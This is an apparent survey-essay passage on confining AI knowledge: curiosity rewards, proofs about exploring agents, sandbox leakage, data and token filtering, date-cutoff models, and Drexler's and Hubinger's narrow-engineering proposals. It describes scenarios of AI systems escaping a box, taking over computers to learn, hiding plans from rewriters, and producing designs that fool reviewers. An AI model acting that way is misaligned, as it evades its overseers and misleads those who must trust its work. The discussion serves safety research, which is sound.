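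Some of the behaviour was useful to the agents in ways the reward did not specify. They learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the emulator, the program imitating the old console, began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. Curiosity had led the agents to a fact about the software running the game that they could not have predicted from the game's rules.

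*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six curiosity rewards in generated environments that varied in size, randomness and layout. Each agent kept a table of what had followed each action. With ten possible states, an agent assigned each outcome of an untried action a probability of 0.1. After one trial, it assigned the outcome that occurred a probability of 0.55, and after ten identical results, 0.92. A reward equal to the log loss would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.9 and then to 0.1, so curiosity about a predictable object would fade quickly.

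With few exceptions, agents seeking information gain were best at discovering every state and building an accurate model. Agents seeking novelty were best at visiting all states evenly. Agents seeking both came close to the best on all three measures and also collected task rewards well. How the six compared depended heavily on the environment, so we have little basis for predicting what a curious system would investigate without knowing its surroundings. These agents were far simpler than a language model, which can look for information by asking questions.

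Confinement may become an obstacle for a curious AI system. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) argues that an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand and act on, which at first favours nearby things. Csaky also conjectures that an agent rewarded for learning progress would put resources into better sensors, memory or means of acting whenever these limited its learning, until the resources required outweighed the gain. The paper proposes experiments but reports none. An agent that never improved its senses despite clear gains would count against the conjecture, as would one that kept improving them regardless of the resources required. If Csaky is right, rewarding a sandboxed system for learning progress gives it a reason to seek information about the world outside.

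### Exploring without limit

A planner that seeks information only for its task stops when the expected benefit no longer outweighs the downsides. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what happens to an agent that can never completely stop seeking information.

Cohen and colleagues study agents with a very strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent must eventually do as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. They also assume that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. They then prove that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about.

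If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated". They regard an advanced agent in the real world as having suffered a severe loss of ability if it no longer has any way to destroy itself.

The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times with bad results and never presses it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can't rule out the eleventh press. The same argument applies to the twelfth, and to any longer sequence of actions that a program could specify.

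Suppose some sequence of actions has at least a 1 percent chance of bursting the reactor each time. The reactor's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 500 is at most 0.7 percent. Over unlimited attempts, the chance falls to zero. Likewise, if such an agent repeatedly had a small, recognisable chance of learning an outside fact, the box would not keep that fact from it forever.

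One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

The theorem gives no timetable, and practical systems rarely have a guarantee that covers every computable world. A sensible agent can also decide to remain ignorant. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and then gives 1, but there is a 50 percent chance that it never will. Future rewards lose 10 percent of their value with each step. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5875, which beats 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again is worth at most about 0.455. An agent that weighs information by its expected benefit stops trying the action at that point, while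 an asymptotically optimal agent has to try it again.

Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, much as the boxed myopic agent BoMAI does, but Mentee also plans for the long term. The cabinet's operators could have a chemist act as the mentor. If the chemist never investigates the next room, Mentee's exploration would stay inside the box, though Mentee could still learn about the room from ordinary readings.

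### Could the drive take over?

In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt imagines a more abrupt failure. Developers train a future language model to look for information that helps with its tasks, but only when a user asks. A user then tells it to collect everything it can find about physics and keeps it running for weeks. Because the model predicts its next output from its previous ones, a long record of gathering information leads it to gather more. In the story, this tendency becomes stronger than its safety training, and the model starts taking over computers and sensors to learn faster.

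For each of the post's four scenarios, Steinhardt estimates a probability of between 3 and 20 percent that "something like it" is possible. For it to actually happen, a capable enough system would also have to attempt it and succeed. Steinhardt ranks this scenario as the third most plausible of the four.

One commenter saw a tension in the mechanism, since a model that continues a pattern should keep making the same sorts of queries. Inventing a completely new way of getting information would break the pattern, unless a series of small steps led to it. Another commenter pointed out that if one user could cause this, a system with a hundred million users should produce thousands of cases at once.

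Steinhardt's story partly answers the first objection, because the model acquired its general drive for information in training, before the user's request. Training could have made the drive flexible, and the long run could have made it persistent. But the post gives no evidence that repetition can make such a drive stronger than safety training, which the whole scenario depends on. The second objection is a good reason to expect smaller versions of the failure to appear first, where developers could notice them.

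The user's request matters as much as the drive. The user asked for all the information available, so every new fact counts as progress on the task, and the system loses its usual reason to stop looking. The cabinet's operators could make a similar change with a few words. A system asked to choose the better setting gains nothing from learning about dips in the mains voltage that lower both yields equally, but it would need to know about them if the operators asked for a complete explanation of why the yield varies.

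## Naming what is forbidden or naming what is permitted

An adversary can keep out only the outside knowledge that somebody has specified, whether training pushes that knowledge into a network or a planner searches for it. A comment under *Censoring out-of-domain representations* makes this the main objection to LaVictoire's plan. The commenter argues that without a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain, the method is just "a patch or a nearest unblocked strategy". "Nearest unblocked strategy" is AI safety jargon for a common pattern in which developers block one plan and the system adopts the most similar plan they haven't blocked.

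Suppose good chemistry alone brings the cabinet's recorded yield to 80 percent. The network could bring it to 90 percent by predicting which technician will read the daily summary, or to 89 percent by predicting how tired the reader will be. If the operators train an adversary to hide the technicians' identities, the network relies on tiredness instead and loses only one point. Blocking that route may leave another that reaches 88 percent. Chemistry becomes the network's best option only after the operators have named and blocked every route that scores above 80 percent, including any that nobody has thought of.

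Another comment calls a permitting list "way more reliable" than a forbidding one. A permitting list excludes anything nobody thought about, such as the goods lift outside the laboratory, while a forbidding list leaves the network free to learn about it. An oversight in a permitting list mostly hurts the chemistry, and the operators will notice when the yield drops, whereas one in a forbidding list may have no visible effect until the network uses what it has learned.

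### A sketch and a translation test

The comments include a rough sketch of how a permitting list might work. It starts with a censor that could remove everything the system knows. If the system has a fixed input channel, the censor would stop it from reliably predicting anything about that channel, past, present or future. If it has a fixed output channel, training would prevent a second network from distinguishing the output from random bits. In the cabinet, censoring the input channel would leave the system unable to predict its own sensor readings, and censoring the output channel would turn its valve commands into noise.

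The next step is to train the censor so that its output contains no information about the permitted subject, and it therefore couldn't remove knowledge of that subject from the system. If the permitted subject were chemistry, the system would lose all its knowledge except chemistry.

The commenter admits that the first step might be "somewhat tricky" and reports no experiment. The developers also have to define the permitted subject through a collection of data, which may imply too small or too large a domain. Records of the cabinet's past runs might permit only the reactions already tried, or everything about heat, including the heating of the building. The commenter thinks it could be hard to know in advance how broad the domain will be. The forbidding list has the same problem of definition, though here the developers have to define chemistry, which they understand, instead of everything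 else.

The suggested test uses machine translation. In 2016 Google described a system that learned to translate between some pairs of languages and could then translate between pairs it had not been trained on. For example, a system trained on Finnish–English and English–Korean, in both directions, might also translate Finnish into Korean. The experimenter would permit only the two trained pairs and check whether the method prevents translation between Finnish and Korean. Another version would block only Finnish to Korean and check whether the system also loses the ability to translate Korean to Finnish.

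This test is demanding because the unwanted skill consists almost entirely of permitted ones. It also meets LaVictoire's request for a simple toy example, since anyone can score a translation. Success would still be weak evidence about the cabinet, where nobody has a complete list of the unwanted skills to score.

### Only what the task requires

Yudkowsky gives a more general version of the permitting list in a work of fiction, where the characters set out principles for building a deliberately limited AI, though they think it unwise to build one without a pressing reason. One principle is that any boundary, inside the system or in the world, should specify what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Another, which he calls "domaining", is that the system should work out only what it needs to know to understand its task, and should ideally keep its thinking about different subjects separate.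 For example, a system designing a tiny mechanical gripper shouldn't be reasoning about its operators at the same time.

Unlike LaVictoire's cap, domaining lets a system know about its operators, as long as it keeps that knowledge out of the design work. Yudkowsky argues that many of the dangers come from combining subjects. The cabinet's timetable of the lights next door is a small example.

It is hard to decide what a task requires. A chemist might reasonably include the temperature of the next room, and a request for a complete explanation of the yield would add the mains voltage. Domaining therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever words the task, and possibly to the system that interprets it.

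The same list of principles includes a broad rule against the system modeling other minds in accurate detail. This one prohibition covers most of what LaVictoire feared about manipulation. It seems sensible to use both rules that name what is forbidden and rules that name what is permitted, but the story offers no method for enforcing either.

### Leaving out documents

Developers of language models have built both kinds of list, and their experiments are the best available evidence on how well each works. A developer can apply a list of forbidden subjects by filtering, which means removing text on those subjects before training.

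In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They wanted to withhold knowledge related to biological weapons, and used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for it. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing two or more of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage.

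When the test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no decline on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on the withheld subject. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid the effects of a rival method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

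Always choosing the longest of the four answers in the original multiple-choice test gives a score of 46 percent, so a model can appear to know biology when it has only learned how people write test questions. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The same problem could mislead operators who question a system about the world outside its box.

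The experiment doesn't answer the objection about definitions. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark to define forbidden knowledge, and they say they did not address the problem of where to draw the boundary. That benchmark and its related datasets had cost over $200,000 to produce. They also chose not to release the text they had filtered out. Filtering a large body of text against a list of what is forbidden gathers the forbidden material in one place, and somebody then has to keep it secure.

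### Leaving out words

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless news story may contain two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to withhold medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

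With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. When asked about health, they sometimes produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

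The results depended heavily on the labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made the filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat impaired everything else the model learned. Even a little remaining text may be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents.

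The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model learns to separate what it has seen in training from what it hasn't. This makes it easy to train the model to refuse medical questions. In a system that plans, however, this ability could have the same drawback as partial erasure, because the system may recognise what it is missing.

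### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Both kinds of filter miss whatever the labels miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that tolerates more mistakes. It keeps the forbidden text in training but reserves a small part of each layer for it:

1. When the model reads text labelled as forbidden, training changes only the reserved parameters.
2. When it reads text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
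3. When it reads unlabelled text, training can change everything.
4. At the end, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters read children's stories in English and Spanish, and the researchers tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text.

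Unlabelled Spanish seems to end up in the reserved parameters because they already handle Spanish and so receive most of the changes. An incomplete list of forbidden material can therefore catch some of what it omits. This is the best experimental answer to the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, but it applies only when the omitted material resembles the listed material, and topics such as a goods lift and a technician's mood have little in common.

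The second experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The model was worse at predicting biology text than one trained without those articles, and worse even than one trained with a broader filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those related subjects than the model trained with the broader filter. The method slowed general learning by 5 or 6 percent. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and tests on such small models can't show whether the method removes a dangerous skill from a large one.

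The approach goes back to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which showed that developers could steer what a network learns from chosen examples into one region and then delete that region. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapted it to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Training stores what the model learns from hazardous text only in designated experts, while general text passes through the others. The method is meant to move knowledge that a model already has, so developers wouldn't need to train a new model from scratch.

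### Nothing after 1930

A cut-off date is probably the simplest way to define what text is permitted. The model may read only text written before a chosen year. Several teams built such models to test forecasting, because predicting a stock market crash isn't a fair test for a model that has already read about it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists others with cut-off years from 1913 to 2024.

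*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained only on old text, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. An earlier version still named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and listed some of the New Deal laws. The larger model also reproduced some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks can come from misdated documents and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

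*A Language Model from 1913* compares several of these models. Each model answered questions about events before and after its cut-off, and another model judged whether the answers showed any knowledge of the event beyond what the question contained. The science scores come from versions without chat training, or from the only version available.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events known | Later events known | Easy science questions |
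|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 30.3% |

The leaks are small, about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. But the models with the most information about events before their cutoff also have the most about events after it. A low leak from a weak model is poor evidence that its training text was clean. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leaks, but it also retained almost nothing from its permitted text.

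Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from journals and other serials. The rule of admitting only text published before 1913 was clear enough, but the developers applied it using the date in the library catalogue, which for a serial was the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore enter as a publication from before 1913.

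*Lüshi-1840* describes a worse failure. Old Chinese books in the open collections carry no dates, so the first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When given the names of the emperors' reigns up to 1840, the resulting model assigned the highest probability to the first character of the next reign's name.

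For the second attempt, a language model classified most of the books by their titles, categories and opening characters, and cleaning rules deleted paragraphs containing names that revealed a later date. The developer left out 825 books that the classifier couldn't date, as a list of permitted material requires. The character for the next reign fell from first place to 203rd. But a search for other signs of later text, which the rules hadn't checked, still found modern material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic and at least four books that appear to be too late. Prefaces from the 1840s had also passed, because the rules looked for reign names only from 1851 onward.

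The list of what was permitted thus depended partly on a list of what was forbidden, which had the usual gaps. None of the tests on the finished model would have revealed the remaining material, because a few stray pages do not measurably add to its very limited knowledge of the later period. That is reassuring about general knowledge of the period, but less so if one page could hold a fact that matters.

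Modern influence can also enter after the initial training on old text. Talkie's developers used Claude, a current language model, to judge its answers during chat training, and the earlier version then answered in bulleted lists. TypewriterLM's developers avoided some of this influence by requiring that the answers used in chat training contain only words from the old source passages and a small set of common function words.

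In either case, good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is ignorant, because a model can write convincingly as if it were 1930 while knowing what happened afterwards. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.8 for matching the intended date, while talkie's chat version scored 87.7.

### Which list costs more

The two groups of experiments used different tests, so their leaks aren't directly comparable, but the side effects of the two methods differ so much that comparing them is still useful. O'Brien and colleagues removed about a twelfth of the documents and saw no loss of ability elsewhere, while a date cut-off removes nearly everything on the modern internet. On the easy science questions in the table, Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either talkie or TypewriterLM, scored 77.4 percent.

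Withheld knowledge explains only part of that gap. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better overall, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference in knowledge. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Poor scans also hurt talkie. In controlled tests, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 percent.

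The style of a test also affects a model's score. When researchers rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. A list that permits clean, plentiful text about the right subject might therefore reduce a model's performance much less than one that permits text by date.

All these models are also small by current standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

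### Facts that arrive later

Neither list does much to stop a model from using facts it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representation of a harmful subject, made them much worse at using the supplied text. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness as filtering.

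In a milder example, Talkie's training text contained nothing about digital computers, but when given a few Python programs, it could sometimes write a correct new one. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than models trained on web text. Still, leaving a subject out of the training text doesn't remove a model's general ability to learn that subject from examples.

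O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage here, because a company could give a filtered model access to a library of sensitive biology only when it is working for people the company trusts. The operators of a sandboxed system could likewise supply one outside fact for one experiment, but they would then have to make sure the system didn't keep it.

### Sentences and sensor readings

People wrote the text in these experiments, usually about some identifiable subject, and developers could inspect it before training began. But the cabinet's network learns from readings, such as temperatures, that don't exist until it acts, so the operators can't inspect them in advance and remove the ones that reveal too much.

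A sensor reading also combines information about more than one thing. Suppose the thermometer shows 81.3 °C, of which 81 degrees come from the reaction and 0.3 from a warm room next door. A filter can delete a sentence about the room and keep the next sentence about the reaction, but it can only give the network both parts of the reading or neither. This is why LaVictoire's proposal acts on the internal representation, where training against an adversary might separate them.

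The box does work as a list of what is permitted in one respect, because the network's data come only from the sensors inside it. Traces of the next room in those readings let in outside information, as modern footnotes in an old book do, but they are harder to use. Inferring the room's temperature from a faint trace takes more data and ability than learning a fact that a footnote states outright.

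A filtered language model can't recover the missing pages unless someone gives it a search tool or shows it the text. A system with sensors, however, keeps receiving information after the filtering is done. Each new reading is a bit like a fact supplied in a prompt, so a system that starts out knowing nothing about the next room may know a good deal within days. It can also run an experiment to find out more.

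A language model that controls the cabinet would need limits on both its reading and its sensors. Manipulation looks especially hard to prevent by limiting what the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language, where other researchers have had mixed results. Knowledge of how people respond to flattery is spread through novels, letters, court records and the news, so removing a twelfth of the documents would remove very little of it. A cutoff date wouldn't help either. Talkie's developers taught it to converse partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals too old to mention the United Nations, and these contain a great deal about how to please people.

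## Systems taught engineering and little else

The opposite of filtering is to start with a system that knows almost nothing and teach it only engineering. Drexler published a plan of this kind nearly two years before LaVictoire's post, in which LaVictoire describes the post's idea as similar to Drexler's.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a deliberately difficult situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them, and nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling them. Drexler looks for ways to get superhuman engineering out of such systems at low risk in the meantime.

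### A learner without its library

The plan depends on separating a system's ability to learn from what it has learned. MDL stands for minimum description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of something. Developers would ask an existing AI system to rewrite a capable system so that it is as short as possible but can still learn. If *L*(*A*) is the length of a candidate system *A* in bits, the task is to find

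the *A* with the smallest *L*(*A*) that passes a broad set of tests after suitable lessons.

Suppose the original system stores 20,000 English words at 40 bits each. The lessons will teach whatever words the tests need, so a version without the vocabulary does just as well and is 800,000 bits shorter. Infants show that this is possible in principle, since they are born knowing no words and can learn any language. The shortened system can't recover the words by reasoning either because, as Drexler points out, it would have no basis for guessing an English dictionary rather than a Chinese or Klingon one.

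The same goes for history, most of biology, and even chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expects the shortened learner to keep only the formal sciences, such as mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. Computer science is awkward for a sandboxed engineer, because one suggested condition for LaVictoire's box is that it contain no general computing devices. A learner that understands computers in general still has no information about a particular computer nearby, but it would need less evidence to work out the details of that machine.

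Plans take up bits too. A plan aimed at the outside world has to refer to particular people, places or machines, none of which helps a system pass tests of learning, so shortening should remove the plan. A scheming system might hide a plan inside a structure that learning requires. Drexler replies that the rewriting process could build a new, compact structure that does the same job, and that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." This is a neat reply, but it relies on an opaque AI system to rewrite honestly. Drexler would therefore start from an early version saved before the system had anything to hide, and assumes that such a version is already good enough at improving AI.

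Drexler noted in 2015 that machine learning already kept learning and knowledge apart, because a short program acquired its knowledge from gigabytes of data. That is only partly true of today's language models. The program is still short, but much of the models' ability to learn quickly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, comes from the same training text as their knowledge. Distillation was meant to separate the two again if they became entangled, but Drexler's report includes no experiment showing that it can.

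### An engineering department made of specialists

Developers would then make copies of the empty learner and teach each copy one subject. Drexler calls this control over the lessons "knowledge metering". Its advantage over probes and adversaries is that developers can check the lessons without being able to read the system's internal representation. His examples of specialists include theorem provers, computer architects and designers of hypersonic aircraft. After the lessons, a second round of shortening could remove what the specialist no longer needs, including its ability to learn more.

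Tasks also carry information, so each new task could start from the same saved state to keep the system from accumulating it. Suppose the system works on 50 molecules in a year, and each reveals 5.6 bits about something new, which is how much Blevins and Quigley's classifier got from a molecule about its author. The system could collect 280 bits if it remembered everything, but would never have more than 5.6 at a time if it restarted for each molecule. Restarting works less well for a reactor that runs for months, because the whole run is one task and the system may need to remember last week's readings.

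A specialist in aerodynamics can't talk to a customer, such as a hospital that wants a quieter pump to fit an old bracket. The report's appendix therefore joins specialists into a complete engineering system.

1. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the request in ordinary language and drawings. It knows the user's language and preferences and the vocabulary of the field, and it produces annotated diagrams and a table of requirements, such as a noise limit of 35 decibels.
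2. A specification generator turns these into a formal, essentially physical description with dimensions, flow rates and noise levels. The word "hospital" need not appear in it.
3. Design generators propose pumps, sometimes starting from a catalogue of earlier designs. Drexler's diagram also has a design searcher, which the text doesn't describe but which presumably looks through these possibilities.
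4. Design evaluators test and score each proposal against the physical requirements, with help from a separate simulation server.
5. A curator adds designs that are new and good enough to the catalogue, preferably in a compact, general form. The system as a whole can then improve with experience even if every specialist restarts.
6. A specification explainer translates the results back into a form that the chat-and-sketch bot can present. It also reports requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to meet.

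The cycle repeats until the user has a satisfactory design. All of the system's knowledge of people is in the part that talks to the user, which Drexler says plays no role in the engineering. This is close to Yudkowsky's "domaining", enforced by separate modules. This separation reduces the danger that a design generator will choose a design for its effect on the customer. The chat-and-sketch bot could still oversell a bad pump, particularly if its training rewarded customer satisfaction.

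### Inference and planning

Drexler has two main reservations about the plan. The first is that developers have to consider what a system could infer as well as what they teach it. They can sometimes set clear limits, but he says that for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of possible inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge."

Even a formal subject can let a system infer facts from another subject it was deliberately not taught. Drexler suggests teaching no geophysics to an AI that designs aircraft. But an aerodynamics course might include the composition of air and its density and temperature at each altitude, which is enough to calculate the strength of the planet's gravity. Knowledge of gravity is hardly dangerous, and an aircraft designer needs it anyway.

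The other reservation is that skill at engineering may carry over to strategic planning. Engineers use means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference. A circuit designer who has a 3-volt signal and needs 5 volts looks for an amplifier, then for a way to power it. Someone who needs a building permit looks for the official who can grant it, then for a way to persuade that official. Drexler writes that, viewed abstractly, the continuum of such methods "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning." An AI system that excels at circuit design may therefore need only different facts to become a strategist, so this approach relies heavily on limiting what the system knows.

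Drexler also acknowledges that safe specialist systems could form a risky system when combined. In the appendix, he expects engineering systems of this sort to be usable safely, but he is judging only a sketch of such systems, and he lists the boundary between a low-risk tool and a high-risk agent as an open question.

### STEM AI

The best-known later version is much simpler, with no distilled learner or baseline model. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, describes training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, such as probes, to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. A model that has no information about people should be much less able to trick them.

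Hubinger judges each of the 11 proposals by the same four criteria. The first is outer alignment, meaning that people would like a model that really pursued the goal it was trained on. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this criterion, because the best possible solvers of scientific problems would seek things, such as resources, that bring them into conflict with people, whatever the problems are about.

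Inner alignment is the problem of getting training to produce a model that pursues the intended goal. STEM AI might still be safe overall if its developers can stop dangerous goals from forming, and Hubinger thinks the absence of human models could make this considerably easier. But a model that reasons only about the sandbox could still create another that reasons about the outside. In the cabinet, a system asked for a better valve controller might design a learning program, which would begin to learn about whatever it was connected to. Hubinger sees two options. Developers could prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that every such search is myopic.

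The remaining criteria concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could train a system this way without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems were for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want from advanced AI. Confining a model to scientific problems could rule out many of those jobs, although he thought the economic gains from solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI.

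STEM AI also can't help make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. Hubinger worried that it might produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no easier to control. STEM AI could perhaps help indirectly, such as by working on simulating a whole brain, but he was unsure whether this was possible or would be useful.

### Designs that only look good

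Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) for the argument that keeping an AI system ignorant of people is worthwhile. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI imagine asking an AI system to design a city's transport network. The system produces a sensible plan with supporting arguments and figures, and the reviewers like it. The reviewers must then decide whether to build the network.

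Suppose one proposal in ten is good and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, bad proposals look good only by accident, and perhaps 5 percent of them pass. An approved proposal then has a 67 percent chance of being good. If the system knows what impresses reviewers and gets 60 percent of its bad proposals through, that chance falls to 14 percent, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject.

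Keeping a system ignorant doesn't remove the problem completely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers will probably adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than one that operates every time the system looks for a design, because it operates only between versions.

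They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A bug that reverses the goal of a system that solves abstract puzzles makes it very bad at puzzles, but the same bug in a system that represents human preferences in detail makes it pursue what people most want to avoid. A system with an accurate model of people also has most of what it needs to manipulate them, so a small design error could turn a system meant to help people into one that manipulates them.

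Some of their other reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. They also think that predicting people, who pursue goals, might produce parts of the system that pursue goals of their own, but that this adds only a little risk.

Evolution offers another reason for hope. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that evolution has optimised human brains very little for science. He inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, so AI may become good at science first. But abilities don't develop separately, and Drexler's continuum is a reason to think that these two rely on many of the same mechanisms.

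### What an engineer needs to know about people

Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why it is hard to do without human models. Most useful tasks are useful to people, so someone has to specify what those people want without mentioning them. This seems nearly impossible for a transport network, which exists to carry passengers with preferences such as not waiting in the rain. Written objectives tend to leave out things that everyone takes for granted. An understanding of people could let a system fill these gaps, but without it the system will follow the specification as written.

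How much this matters depends on the job. A commenter on *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* ranks three jobs by how much the system must know about the world. Theoretical mathematics requires no such knowledge, curing cancer requires a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology, and winning a war or an election requires knowledge of society. The commenter also expects competition to weaken the limits, since whoever gives a system fuller and more recent data is likely to win. LaVictoire's cabinet falls somewhere between the first job and the second, so it is fairly well suited to separation.

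Keeping a system ignorant of people may also rule out other safety methods. Garrabrant debated this with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). In Shah's summary, the main counterargument is that people may want to oversee how a system thinks as well as what it does. A system trained under such oversight is likely to learn about its overseers to satisfy them. Developers might therefore have to choose between a system that knows little about people and one whose thinking people have helped to correct. LaVictoire's method partly avoids this choice because its adversary is a small network and no human judges the system's thoughts.

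Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the theory of minds, has made a more general argument against separation: to have large effects on the world, a system needs a great deal of new understanding, and understanding is more than stored data. A computer simulation of a coffee cup contains facts about the cup, but something still has to connect those facts with picking up cups, talking about them and recognizing new ones. Benson-Tilsen calls whatever makes these connections and extends an idea to new situations "agency", and concludes that new understanding needs agency.

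If an existing agent absorbs new understanding, its concepts change, and its values may change too, because it expresses them in those concepts. Otherwise, something else has to use that understanding, and it may have different aims. A program that searches for solutions to hard problems may also find a mind, something that can keep making discoveries. On this view, a STEM AI that made deep discoveries would be an agent, whatever subject its developers had confined it to.

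Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that he uses "agency" and "values" very broadly. He also leaves open whether an agent could use new understanding while keeping its old values, for example by acting on that understanding only when the consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. His argument is most persuasive for discoveries that require new concepts, and much less so for a better catalyst, which a system might find by trying sensible combinations. Carrying out a laboratory procedure may not require more agency than following a recipe, which also involves keeping track of several things and coping with surprises.

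### Chemistry models against general models

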